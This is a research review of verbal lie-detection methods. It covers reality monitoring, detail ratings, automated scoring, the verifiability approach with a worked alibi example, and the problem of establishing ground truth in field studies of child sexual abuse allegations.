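Masip, Sporer and colleagues (2005) reviewed the early research on lies in *The detection of deception with the reality monitoring approach*. Gancedo and colleagues report that this review reached no firm conclusion but found contextual information and realism the most promising criteria. Gancedo and colleagues then pooled 251 effect sizes from 40 studies. They excluded studies in which people rated their own memories, so their results concern judging other people's accounts, as an assessor does. A positive effect size (d) means that true accounts scored higher than false ones.

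| Criterion | Number of estimates | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Time information | 23 | 0.51 |
| Reconstructability | 5 | 0.44 |
| Realism | 9 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | 7 | 0.36 |
| Sensory information | 18 | 0.36 |
| Spatial information | 25 | 0.25 |
| Emotion | 15 | 0.02 |
| Cognitive operations | 33 | −0.11 |

Emotion did not distinguish true accounts from invented ones. Time information distinguished them best, and was the only one of the eight criteria for which the researchers could expect a positive effect in most further studies. Results for the other criteria varied so much that invented accounts may score higher on them in some settings. In the studies that scored sounds and sights separately, the average d was 0.66 for sounds and 0.45 for sights. Both exceed the figure for sensory information overall, presumably because the averages come from different sets of studies.

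Signs of reasoning were more common in lies, as the theory predicts, but the average effect was about as weak as that of a typical cue to deception. One reason may be that coders cannot distinguish reasoning used to invent a story from reasoning about a real event. The waiter's remark about the bank could be a step in inventing a robbery, but real victims also try to work out why someone chose them.

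In adults, true accounts contained fewer signs of reasoning than invented ones, with an effect of −0.28. Gancedo and colleagues found the reverse in children, with a d of 0.63 at ages 3 to 8 and 0.22 at ages 9 to 16. The estimate for the younger group comes from only 129 children, but an assessor has no basis for treating signs of reasoning as evidence against a child's account.

For total scores, d was just under 0.55, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.65. With an effect of that size, about 29 per cent of invented accounts would score above the average true one. The eight-criterion total did worse (d = 0.46) than the total of the four categories used by Vrij and colleagues (d = 0.80). The 0.80 is based on only two estimates, so further studies may lower it, but including emotion and reasoning in a total would probably add more noise than information.

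Oberlader and colleagues had earlier found an effect size of 1.26 for total reality monitoring scores, more than twice the estimate by Gancedo and colleagues. Even the lower estimate may also be too high, because Gancedo and colleagues left out unpublished manuscripts.

### Rating only how detailed a statement is

Verschuere and colleagues reduced the list to a single cue, how detailed a statement is, and treated a high rating as a sign of truth. They took the best cut-off from each of their two alibi experiments and applied it to the other. Ratings of detail classified 65 and 67 per cent of the alibis correctly, compared with 50 and 52 per cent for free judgements of lying. Both experiments used the same 64 alibis, so this tested the cut-offs on new judges but not on new statements. A further experiment used new material, German interview transcripts, and again ratings of detail differed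 between true and false statements while free judgements did not.

The researchers also tried the method in live interviews. Four interviewers spoke to 23 truthful people and 21 liars, rated each account from 0 to 10 for detail, and accepted it as true if it scored six or more. They correctly judged 91 per cent of the truthful people and 67 per cent of the liars.

In two other experiments, judges who used only detail were correct 59 and 66 per cent of the time, while those who considered several cues, including detail, were correct 54 and 59 per cent of the time. Using a single cue does not help if the cue is poor, as when judges of videotaped statements rated how much the speaker looked away and their ratings hardly differed between lies and true statements.

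The method did less well on another set of stories. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, used 243 stories about events the writers had experienced in the previous six months and 262 by people who had read only a summary of such an event and imagined the rest. Ratings of detail separated the two sets with a d of 0.30, which is not comparable with the 1.11 from the alibi experiments. The AUCs are comparable, and they fell from about 0.71 to 0.58. Part of the fall may be because each story had only about three judges.

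In a second experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, people's ratings of detail separated true from invented stories with a d of 0.36. A language model had reworded the invented stories to mislead a computer program, so this figure doesn't measure the effect for lies in people's own words. In the original wording, the true stories averaged 311 words and the invented ones 275, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, so counting words would have separated the stories about as well as asking people to rate the detail.

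### Scoring by computer

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for features that a computer can count instead. The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) counts words in categories such as emotion and social life. Researchers have also used named-entity recognition, which finds names and dates, and counted these instead of details.

These substitutes miss details that do not use the expected words. In the waiter's account, a search for names and dates would find "Saturday" but not the red cap or the man's arm in the till. It would also find "Mondays," which is irrelevant to when the robbery took place. A list of perception words would catch "heard" in "I heard glass break," but it would also count the hearsay "I heard he was in debt." Loconte and colleagues nevertheless cite recent comparisons in which hand coding was not necessarily better than automatic coding. They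 also cite a review of studies using LIWC, in which programs that used features chosen from theory classified 51 to 69 per cent of statements correctly, while programs that selected features from the data classified 65 to 74 per cent correctly.

Loconte and colleagues compared how well people and computers judged 62 interview transcripts, 32 truthful and 30 deceptive. Laypeople classified 54.7 per cent correctly. People with forensic expertise, whom the researchers had trained in reality monitoring (RM), classified only 59.4 per cent correctly. The experts might have rated the RM criteria badly or combined good ratings badly, or the criteria might have carried little information about whether these interviews were truthful. To test these explanations, the researchers trained programs on the experts' ratings and on automatic RM scores. If the experts' only mistake had been combining good ratings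 badly, a program using the same ratings should have beaten them. Programs that used RM criteria alone did not significantly outperform the human judges, which suggests that the criteria were uninformative here.

Accuracy rose to 69.4 per cent when the programs also used signs of mental effort, such as shorter and simpler sentences, and to 77.3 per cent when they selected from a broad set of language features. The interviewers had asked unexpected questions designed to make lying harder, so signs of effort were more likely to appear in these transcripts than in an ordinary statement. With only 62 transcripts, a program that selects its own features may pick up patterns specific to the sample, so the 77.3 per cent figure should be tested on other interviews.

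A language model can recognise that "his sleeve dripped on the receipts" describes something visible, which a word list may miss, but this does not show whether the writer saw the sleeve. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models judge whether 700 statements were truthful, with and without access to the literature on one of seven theories of deception. RM was not among the seven, though one of them holds that truthful accounts contain more details and complications. The models were correct 54.5 per cent of the time with the literature and 54.6 per cent without it. The literature mostly changed how often they judged statements truthful, from 32 per cent under one theory to 88 per cent under another. Because the study tested verdicts, it does not show how well the models could count details for an assessor.

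### Lies inside mostly true accounts

Most of these experiments compare a true account with an entirely invented one, but many liars change only part of a true story. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which 67 and 86 per cent of liars said they had based their accounts on events they had experienced.

Loconte and Kleinberg asked 1,042 people to write a true account of an event from the past two years and a deceptive version of the same event. The lies had a purpose, such as getting more compensation after a car accident or denying that they had driven a speeding car. The writers then marked the false parts and said where each came from. A typical deceptive version was about two-thirds true, and the false third came largely from other experiences in the writer's life. The researchers had told people to alter the event instead of making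 up a new one, so the two-thirds figure does not show how much truth lies usually contain.

This dilution affects any score based on richness. Suppose true passages contain 12 details per 100 words and invented passages contain 9. A wholly invented account then has 3 fewer details per 100 words than a true one. If only a third of the account is invented, it has (2 × 12 + 9) / 3 = 11, which is 1 fewer. If the spread of scores stays the same, d also falls to a third. The pooled RM effect of 0.55 would shrink to about 0.18, with an AUC of 0.55, and the best cut-off would classify about 54 per cent of accounts correctly. If the false third comes from a real experience on another day, it may be as rich as the rest, in which case the difference disappears.

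A language model that Loconte and Kleinberg trained on these accounts classified 64 per cent correctly, so the texts contained a few usable differences. Scoring passages separately to avoid the dilution is difficult because an assessor does not know in advance which passages are false. It could help in principle, since one earlier experiment found that lies inside a true account did not differ in quality from lies inside an invented one, which suggests that false passages keep whatever weaknesses they have. But when researchers compared the doubtful part of a statement with a part known to be true, detection did not improve.

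The waiter may have watched the whole robbery and then pocketed what the thief had left in the till. In that case, he would have to lie only about how much the thief took, and all 11 details in his account would come from memory.

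## Counting the details that could be checked

A method that looks for signs of memory is unlikely to expose a waiter who lies only about the money. The verifiability approach (VA) looks instead at which details a narrator is willing to give. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) expected liars to avoid, where possible, details that an investigator could check. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, they tested this on 38 people, who wrote truthfully or deceptively about what they had done in a recent half-hour.

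According to this theory, a liar wants to give plenty of detail, because people tend to believe detailed accounts, but every detail could lead an investigator to evidence against him. He can avoid this risk by giving details that nobody can check. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who lit a cigarette in the park, dropped it on the wet grass when a rabbit startled him, and swore because it was his last. This would score well on reality monitoring (RM), and the rabbit might pass as an unexpected complication in criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), but an investigator could not check any of it.

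The verifiability approach relies much less on memory than CBCA and RM do. A liar who borrows a real experience from another day still cannot name a shopkeeper who saw him there on the day in question. An honest witness only has to remember ordinary facts, such as whom she met and how she paid.

The theory assumes that a liar thinks someone may check his story, knows which details leave evidence, and cares about the consequences if a check exposes him. A man who expects an insurer to pay a small claim without investigating can safely invent a receipt. The theory also assumes that honest people can offer checkable details, but someone who spent the evening alone at home may have none. Like the other explanations of how liars behave, it does not cover sincere false memories.

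### Scoring an alibi

A coder first marks every detail about what the narrator did or perceived and where and when it happened, much as in RM. The coder then decides which of these details someone could check. A detail usually counts as checkable if it belongs to one of the following kinds of activity.

| Kind of activity | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Done with an identifiable person | "I played chess with my neighbour, Ruth Adler" | "I played chess with a man in the park" |
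| Seen by an identifiable person | "The librarian on duty watched me jam the printer" | "Some people in the street saw me fall" |
| Caught on camera | "I waited under the camera at the station entrance" | "I waited under a tree" |
| Recorded in some other way | "I took out £40 at the bank on the corner" | "I found £40 in an old coat" |

The witness does not need a name. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues counted a person behind a sandwich counter as identifiable because the place and time were known. Suppose someone broke into an office between six and seven in the evening, and a suspect gives this alibi:

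> At six I walked along the canal. Two boys were throwing bread to a swan. At twenty past, Mr Osei sold me a lamp in his shop on Bridge Street, and I paid by card. Afterwards I sat on a bench by the lock and ate an apple.

| Part of the alibi | Details | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| The canal | At six; walked; along the canal; boys throwing bread | 0 of 4 |
| The shop | At twenty past; Mr Osei sold me a lamp; in his shop on Bridge Street; paid by card | 4 of 4 |
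| The bench | Afterwards; sat on a bench; by the lock; ate an apple | 0 of 4 |
| **Total** | **12** | **4** |

The count of checkable details is 4, and their share of all details is 4/12, or 0.33. Some researchers divide by the number of uncheckable details instead, which gives 4/8, or 0.5, so a reader has to know which ratio a study used.

One remark can change the score a good deal. If the suspect adds that a camera covers the bench, the coder would also count the four details about the bench as checkable, and the share would double to 0.67 (not counting the camera itself). Coders still agree closely once they have a detailed scheme. The intraclass correlation for checkable details was 0.93 in the study by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues and 0.98 in *Insurance Based Lie Detection* (Harvey, Vrij and colleagues, 2017).

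### Telling people that someone will check

An honest person may not think to mention Mr Osei, because she does not know he would be useful to an investigator. Interviewers can therefore use an information protocol, in which they explain before the statement what makes a detail checkable and warn that someone may check. Harvey and colleagues told people making insurance claims that liars prefer to avoid verifiable details, and that an analyst would look for such details in their statements. They then listed the kinds of activity that count as verifiable.

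The warning should widen the difference because only honest people can easily act on it. They can add the shopkeeper and the card payment. Liars who add such details are more likely to be caught, a risk that is much smaller for liars coached in CBCA.

Researchers first used the protocol to find out whether explaining the method would stop it from working. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, in *The verifiability approach* (2014), collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and warned half of them. According to Harvey and colleagues, the warning led truth tellers to give more checkable details but did not change the number liars gave. They add that, without the warning, the method had failed to separate true from false statements in insurance claims.

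Liars can, however, arrange checkable support for a false story. A burglar can buy a lamp on the way to the burglary, or ask a friend to confirm the story. Vernham, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations*, cite surveys in which 61 per cent of people believed they could find someone to give them a false alibi, and 82 per cent said they would lie for a romantic partner.

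Harvey and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protocol with a model statement, a 377-word example about a day at a motor race that was full of named people, photographs and videos. They expected truth tellers to match its level of checkable detail and liars to make up the length with details that nobody could check. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues report a large effect with the model statement (d = 1.22). But the truth tellers and liars also claimed for different kinds of events, which may leave different amounts of evidence even when everyone is honest. People who had lost or damaged an item worth at least £100 in the last three years, or had one stolen, became the truth tellers, and the others became the liars. Of the 40 truth tellers, 21 claimed for accidental damage, compared with 6 of the 40 liars, who mostly claimed for theft or loss. In another experiment, reported in *Using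 a model statement to enhance the verifiability approach*, people described true and false negative events from their own lives, half of them after reading a model statement. The false accounts contained more uncheckable details than the true ones but just as many checkable details.

### How well the count separates true from false

Two meta-analyses published in March 2021 pooled the available studies: *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues) and *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer). The table gives the average effects, with the number of comparisons in brackets. The measure g is d with a small correction for sample size.

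| Measure | Palena and colleagues (g) | Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checkable details | 0.42 (20) | 0.49 (28) |
| Share of details that are checkable | 0.49 (18) | 0.49 (26) |
| Number of uncheckable details | −0.25 (15) | −0.31 (20) |

The two analyses agree, which is reassuring because Vrij and Nahari, who helped to develop the method, co-wrote only one of them. But both must have drawn on many of the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmations. An effect of 0.49 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and the best cut-off would classify about 60 per cent of statements correctly if half were true. That is no better than the pooled result for total RM scores.

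Neither team found that uncheckable details reliably separate liars from truth tellers, although liars gave more on average in both teams' data. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer's data were only 1.12 times as likely if a difference existed as if it did not, which leaves the question open. The theory predicts that liars will give more uncheckable details because they use them to replace riskier, checkable ones. Nahari has since suggested comparing liars' uncheckable details with their own checkable ones. In the experiment by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, both liars and truth tellers gave more uncheckable details than checkable ones, probably because few details of any kind meet the strict definition of checkable, so this comparison can hardly prove the theory wrong.

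The size of the effect varied with the setting. Palena and colleagues found that the difference in the count was larger when interviewers used the information protocol, and that it also depended on whether the statement described an event. The medium in which people gave their statement affected the share of checkable details. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer found a much larger difference in the count when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and a smaller one when researchers offered an incentive to appear credible. The smaller difference with incentives is worrying for real cases, where people have far more to gain or lose. It also conflicts with DePaulo's review, in which motivated liars were easier to detect. However, studies with and without incentives may also have differed in other ways.

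Palena and colleagues thought the method had good potential but called for replications and field studies. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer asked for larger samples and independent replications. Independent work was needed because at least one of the method's three originators had co-authored each of the 13 published reports that a 2020 review found.

### A replication by another team

Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated the experiment with mock criminals, registering their predictions and coding scheme before collecting data. They thought theirs might be the first study fully independent of the originators, although Verschuere had long worked with Nahari and Vrij on other research. Thirty-four people stole and copied a statistics exam on a Dutch university campus, while 38 went about their normal business there. All 72 then heard that they were suspects and that an interviewer would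 check their details, and wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual.

| | True statements | False statements | d | d in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable details | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| All details | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 | 1.56 |

The main prediction held, but the effect was less than half as large as in the original. One honest participant gave 43 checkable details, and without that participant's statement, d falls to 0.46. The share of checkable details did not reliably separate the groups (d = 0.23).

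In both studies, counting all the details worked better than counting only the checkable ones. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues therefore question whether sorting details by whether they can be checked is worth the extra work. Ratings of checkability and of detail did about equally well in the 2023 alibi experiments by Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, so this doubt remains.

The replication may also have been a weak test of the method. Truth tellers had 15 minutes on campus, half as long as in the original, and so less time to meet people or leave records. Only 46 per cent of participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details, even though the experimenter had told them so. Among these 33 people, d was 0.64, but the uncertainty range included zero, so the result does not show that expecting a check made the difference larger. University researchers cannot easily obtain camera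 footage or trace strangers, and participants probably know this. Police officers and insurers can make the threat of a check more credible, which is one reason field studies could give different results.

### Problems for an interviewer

The UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST) offers working interviewers *A short guide to aid in deception detection*, which explains how to obtain checkable details from cooperative people and use the number of details to help judge an account. However, the number that separates true statements from false ones is not consistent across experiments with mock crimes. False statements averaged 7.0 checkable details in the original Israeli study, and true statements averaged 7.2 in the Dutch replication, so seven details would be typical of a liar in the first study and of a truth teller in the second.

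Using the proportion of details that are checkable partly solves this problem. Vernham and colleagues favour proportions because they adjust for some people talking more than others. But they do not adjust for what the person was doing. Someone who spent the hour shopping will have a higher proportion of checkable details than someone who spent it walking by the canal, even if both are honest. An assessor would also still need a cut-off.

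Coding also takes time. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, report that practitioners often tell them they cannot count details during a live interview. Those practitioners were talking about total details. Counting checkable ones is harder, because the interviewer also has to judge whether each detail can be checked while listening and thinking of the next question. Kleinberg, Nahari and Verschuere, in *Using the verifiability of details as a test of deception*, proposed a framework for automating the coding, which could help with transcripts. Nahari still treated coding as one of the main areas with unsolved problems in *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection* (2023).

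### Complications, common knowledge and excuses

Vrij and colleagues proposed cues that an interviewer could notice while listening. A complication is anything that happens to the narrator and makes the story less simple, such as a friend who waits at the wrong entrance. Unlike its counterpart in CBCA, it does not have to be unexpected, so a planned detour through another town counts. A common-knowledge detail is something anyone could say about that kind of event. A self-handicapping strategy is an excuse for not giving information. They expected complications to be more common in true accounts, and common-knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies to be more common in lies.

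| Cue | Example | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | "The lamp shop was shut, so we took the bus into town" | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Common-knowledge details | "We went to the museum and looked at the paintings" | −0.40 to −0.46 |
| Self-handicapping strategies | "I can't say much about the ride, it was over so fast" | −0.37 to −0.50 |
| Total details, for comparison | | 0.28 to 0.45 |

The ranges cover separate analyses of people's first accounts, the new information in their second accounts, and the two together. Complications did best, and they are also easier to count because each one contains several details. Vrij and colleagues count seven details but only one complication in a sentence about the friend at the wrong entrance.

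Combining signs of truth with signs of lying may also help with the lack of a cut-off. An interviewer can divide the number of complications in a person's account by the total number of complications, common-knowledge details and excuses. An account with six complications, two common-knowledge details and one excuse would have a ratio of 6/9, or 0.67. The ratio allows for how talkative the person is, but nobody has established how high it should be for an interviewer to believe them.

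These cues rest on the older theory about invention rather than the one about checking. The detail about the friend at the wrong entrance counts in the narrator's favour even if an investigator cannot confirm it. The new cues can also contradict CBCA. If the cyclist who forgot the van's colour adds that she was too shocked to notice it, an interviewer could score the remark as a self-handicapping strategy and count it against her.

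The researchers who proposed these cues also published all the samples in the meta-analysis: 18 for complications, 12 for common-knowledge details and 13 for excuses. Every study offered an incentive and none used written statements, so the analysis could not test whether motivation or the difference between speech and writing affected the results, although Vrij and colleagues list both among the factors that did not. These results therefore give an assessor no basis for applying the cues to a written account.

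Caso, Cavagnis and colleagues (2023), whose paper is also titled *Cues to deception*, tested the cues on 78 people at an Italian university. A third told the truth about a memorable day, a third lied about half of it, and a third lied about all of it. Complications separated truth tellers from liars, but the other two cues did not. The study was only large enough to detect a large effect, so it could easily have missed differences as small as those in the table.

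### A checkable detail and a checked one

A coder can give the alibi about the lamp its VA score of four from the statement alone, and the score stays the same whether or not the details turn out to be true. The four checkable details show at most that the suspect was willing to give information that could expose him. If an officer then visits the shop and Mr Osei remembers the sale, she has evidence that the suspect was there, and that evidence doesn't depend on how liars usually behave. If Mr Osei was on holiday that week, the same details count against the suspect.

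As with CBCA, a low score does not show that a person is lying. Caso and colleagues point out that a truth teller may have no camera footage to offer. A high score is weak evidence of truthfulness if the narrator never expected a check or faces no consequences from one. A language model, for example, can supply a name, a time and a receipt number for a purchase that nobody made.

Even a successful check may not confirm the part of the account that matters. CREST warns interviewers that if someone names a person who was at an event, finding that this person exists does not prove the account unless their presence can also be verified. In the alibi, a bank record would show that somebody used the suspect's card, but not who used it.

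Vernham and colleagues compared pairs of friends who all claimed to have visited a park together. Truth-telling pairs had gone round the park together, answering questions about it. In lying pairs, one friend had gone round it alone while the other stole £20 from an office. The friend in the park could give many true, checkable details about the visit, but these did not show that the thief had been there. Vernham and colleagues therefore counted separately the details that could show the two had been together and that a source other than the friends, such as a third person or a camera, could confirm. Truth-telling pairs gave more of these details than lying pairs. They also gave more when they wrote a statement together than when they wrote separately, while lying pairs did not.

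The assessor therefore has to know which part of a story is in dispute before deciding what to check. If the break-in happened at a quarter to seven, the police could confirm all four details about the lamp and still not know where the suspect was.

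## Establishing the truth independently in studies of real cases

To test a scoring method on real statements, researchers need to know the truth about dozens of cases, and they have to establish it without relying on the statements. In a case of alleged sexual abuse there may be no witness, recording or injury, which is often why an expert was asked to analyse the statement. If researchers let the statement influence whether they classify a case as true or false, the method's scores can agree with their classifications even if the scores are unrelated to the truth.

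Suppose the police receive 100 true and 100 false allegations, and half of each kind score high on criteria-based content analysis (CBCA). A high scorer is then as likely to be lying as a low scorer. But judges find rich accounts convincing, so they convict in 80 of the 100 high-scoring cases and in 20 of the 100 low-scoring ones. A researcher who counts convictions as true allegations and acquittals as false ones would wrongly conclude that 80% of true allegations score high, compared with 20% of false ones.

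| | High score | Low score | Share with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True allegations | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| False allegations | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Convictions, counted as true | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Acquittals, counted as false | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The real AUC is 0.5, but the researcher would report an effect size of 1.5 (counting a high score as 1 and a low score as 0). This would happen even if the judges had never heard of CBCA, as long as quoted speech and plentiful detail impressed them, because both also raise a statement's CBCA score.

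Real courts also have other evidence, but this only partly solves the problem. If outside evidence settled half of the cases correctly, regardless of score, and judges decided the rest by the richness of the account, high scores would make up 65 per cent of the convictions and 35 per cent of the acquittals. The worthless score would still show an effect of 0.63, about what some of the field studies below report.

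### When experts supply the truth

An expert's opinion can distort a study in the same way a verdict can. *A systematic review of the validity of Criteria-based Content Analysis* (Sporer and Masip, 2024) found several field studies in which the experts who judged a statement's credibility also decided whether it counted as true, often using some of the criteria the study was supposed to test.

Steck and colleagues examined 138 Munich reports, and treating these as a test of CBCA would be circular in the same way. The 79 statements that the experts called credible scored 3.45 standard deviations higher than the other 59, a larger gap in total scores than in any of the studies with outside evidence about the facts.

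*Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* (2020) has a less obvious form of the problem. Its author, Niveau, who also worked on the Geneva study by Welle and colleagues, started with 127 files on children's allegations and kept 96. The excluded files included any in which no confession, retraction, testimony or physical or medical evidence confirmed the expert's decision. This removes unsupported opinions, but also every case in which the evidence proved the expert wrong. Suppose an expert guesses in 100 cases, and good evidence later shows that 50 of the allegations were true and 50 false. The expert will be right in about 50 cases by luck. A researcher who keeps only those cases will find that the expert was always right, and that whatever the expert looked for in the statements distinguishes true ones from false.

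### Evidence from outside the statement

The table ranks the evidence that researchers have used, starting with the kinds that depend least on the statement.

| Evidence | Link to the statement | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of the event, or footage of the suspect somewhere else | Almost none | It may miss part of the event, or the narrator may have given the wrong day |
| DNA and other physical traces | Little | Traces can come from innocent contact or from another person, and many real offences leave none |
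| A witness who does not know the narrator | Little, if the witness has not heard the account | The witness may be mistaken or have seen only part of the event |
| A polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning | Little, though the questions come from the allegation | Truthful people can fail and liars can pass |
| A confession | Some, since police can confront a suspect with a detailed account | Innocent people may confess under pressure, and guilty ones may admit only part |
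| A retraction | Strong, since it comes from the same narrator | A child may withdraw a true allegation because the family wants it to go away |
| A verdict | Strong, since the court weighs the statement itself | Courts acquit when in doubt, and sometimes convict innocent people |

A source for the truth of a case can be independent of the statement and still be inaccurate. If a researcher sorted cases by tossing a coin, the result would be completely independent of the statements, but every method would look worthless. Errors unrelated to the statement shrink the measured difference between true and false statements, but errors influenced by the statement can create a difference where none exists. A polygraph is therefore a poor guide to the truth, but it is less likely to make a bad method look good than a verdict, which may rest on the statement.

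The reliability of confessions varies with the legal system. Sporer and Masip consider them hardly reliable where police may use confrontational interrogation or where suspects can bargain for a lighter sentence. Even a real offender's confession may leave things out. *A true denial or a false confession* (2018), which used court records to decide which suspects' statements were true, acknowledges that some who confessed may have given a "sweetened version" of the crime.

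*Motives for Filing a False Allegation of Rape* (2017) rejects judicial outcomes as a substitute for ground truth. An acquittal is an especially poor substitute, because a court must acquit if it cannot rule out innocence, even when it has not found that the accuser lied. A conviction also adds little to a confession as evidence, because a confession makes a conviction far more likely.

Even good evidence usually resolves only one question about a statement. DNA may show that someone abused a child, but not that the child named the right person. A confirmed alibi shows that the suspect was elsewhere, but not whether the accuser was lying or mistaken. The "false" group in a field study can therefore contain lies, false memories and wrong identifications, as well as true allegations that nobody could confirm.

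### What selecting clear cases does to a sample

Few cases have strong evidence either way, so researchers who require it have to discard most of the cases they find. Akehurst and colleagues (2011) searched police records in central England and found 176 cases but could use only 31. They accepted an allegation as true if it met at least three of five conditions: medical evidence such as DNA, a video of the event, support from a victim or witness who did not know the child, a guilty verdict, and a confession made before any plea bargain.

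To count as false, an allegation had to meet three of four conditions: the offence could not have happened as the child described, other evidence such as camera footage ruled it out at the stated time, the child had retracted fully and plausibly, and the accused had consistently pleaded not guilty. Cases with any sign to the contrary were excluded, which left 21 true and 10 false allegations.

Both the true and the false accounts in this sample are unusual. A court that has a video of the abuse hardly needs an expert to analyse the child's words, so the true accounts come mostly from cases in which nobody would use CBCA. The false accounts are ones that investigators managed to disprove, so a careful lie that includes nothing a camera could contradict is unlikely to be among them. The study may therefore compare true accounts with the clumsier lies, and the difference between them may be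 larger than an assessor would see in practice.

Relaxing the rules brings back the opposite error, classing true accounts as doubtful. Many researchers put allegations without supporting evidence in the doubtful group, although Sporer and Masip point out that a good number may come from real victims. In Geneva, the 40 confirmed accounts scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than the 20 unconfirmed ones. If a quarter of the unconfirmed accounts were true and scored like the confirmed ones, the difference between true and false accounts would be about 0.9 standard deviations. The Geneva raters' tendency to believe unconfirmed accounts would also look less like a bias.

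### Five studies of alleged child sexual abuse

The table gives Sporer and Masip's calculations for five studies that compared stronger with weaker allegations. The brackets give the 95 per cent uncertainty range.

| Study | Counted as true | Counted as false | Average g per criterion | g for the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues (1997), Israel | 76 | 13 | 0.40 | 0.82 (0.23 to 1.42) |
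| Craig and colleagues (1999), Utah | 35 | 13 | 0.31 | 0.59 (−0.05 to 1.23) |
| Akehurst and colleagues (2011), England | 21 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.85 (0.08 to 1.61) |
| Roma and colleagues (2011), Italy | 60 | 49 | 0.91 | 2.66 (2.15 to 3.18) |
| Welle and colleagues (2016), Geneva | 40 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.67 (0.12 to 1.21) |

Lamb and colleagues took particular care to assess the evidence independently of the CBCA scores. More than 20 practitioners, including prosecutors, defence lawyers and doctors, helped them draw up scales for rating medical, physical and other evidence. At least two raters who did not know the scores then judged how likely each allegation was to be true. They called an allegation unlikely only if something contradicted it, and they never counted a lack of medical findings against a child.

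This produced few implausible cases. Of 98 allegations, the raters called 53 very likely (with an average total of 7.1 out of 14 criteria), 23 quite likely (5.8), 9 questionable (5.3), 10 quite unlikely (4.7) and 3 very unlikely (5.3). They had set aside another 14 as impossible to judge. The average score mostly fell as the evidence weakened, and the slight rise at the end comes from only three children. With only 13 implausible accounts in the main comparison, a single account changes the share that contains a criterion by almost eight percentage points. The evidence was often thin, and in 44 of the 98 cases the raters had only one kind.

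Craig and colleagues relied mainly on confessions for their 35 confirmed cases, and 34 of the suspects had confessed before any plea bargain. Their classification of 13 cases as doubtful is less secure. In seven, the child had taken back the allegation, and in nine, the accused had passed a polygraph test. Seven of the doubtful cases contained medical evidence, which Craig and colleagues discounted in four for reasons such as consensual sex with someone of the child's own age. Any true allegations left in this group would have reduced the difference in scores between the confirmed and doubtful cases. Craig and colleagues reported a significant difference in total scores after adjusting for the children's age and the interviewers' training, which removes some of the variation between accounts. The table compares the scores without this adjustment.

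Welle and colleagues started with 225 statements from the Geneva police, of which 93 concerned sexual abuse and 60 were available for analysis. They accepted a confession only if it matched what the child had described. This guards against relying on a confession to something minor, but it is a good test only if the police had not already told the suspect what the child said.

Roma and colleagues filtered their cases most heavily. They began with 487 allegations from Italian courts and kept only those in which the child and the testimony met certain conditions. For example, the child had to have an IQ above 70 and describe physical contact with a known person in at least 1,000 words, not counting articles, prepositions and conjunctions. This left 158 convictions and 81 acquittals. The researchers then looked for telephone taps, independent witnesses, pornographic material that showed the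 child, DNA, or a confession that the accused had not withdrawn. They found at least one of these in 92 of the convictions and in none of the acquittals.

They dropped the 66 convictions without such evidence but kept the acquittals. They then removed more cases with suggestive questions. Three forensic experts, who had seen neither the testimony nor the verdict, judged from the evidence whether abuse was likely in each remaining case. They kept a case only if the experts agreed with the court, and excluded testimony that a judge had taken without the help of a child expert.

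The confirmed group has solid support, but the unconfirmed group may reintroduce circularity. Before the last exclusions, 147 cases lacked outside evidence, of which 66 had ended in conviction and 81 in acquittal. With little evidence besides the child's testimony, courts presumably convict more often when that testimony is rich. If so, dropping the convictions removed many of the richest uncorroborated accounts, and the accounts in the remaining acquittals were thinner than average whether or not the abuse happened. The experts could not correct this, because they knew only that the evidence was missing.

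A g of 2.66 corresponds to an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 for the three raters in Geneva. In an earlier study from Arizona, Tascha Boychuk (1991) also used court outcomes to help define both groups. She compared 50 allegations that had ended in a confession and criminal sanctions with 25 that a court had dismissed, in which the accused had passed a polygraph test and an expert thought abuse unlikely. Her average per criterion was 0.86, close to the Italian figure and more than twice that of any other study in the table.

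Circularity would produce this pattern, but there are only five or six studies, and they differ in too many other ways to show that it was the cause. Roma and colleagues analysed long free narratives without suggestive questions, in which the criteria are more likely to appear than in the poor interviews in Utah. The sorting rules also cannot be ranked neatly, since Akehurst and colleagues used verdicts too, though never without stronger evidence.

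Age explains little of the Italian result. Children in confirmed cases were on average 9.2 years old and those in unconfirmed cases 7.8, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. If age affected scores as strongly as in Israel, where the correlation between age and score was 0.40, it would account for about 0.16 of the 2.66 standard deviations between the two groups' scores. In Geneva, where the children in confirmed cases were 1.7 years older, the same calculation gives 0.18 out of 0.67, more than a quarter of the effect. In England the children with false allegations were about two years older, so age cannot have produced the difference there.

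### Births, accidents and perjury

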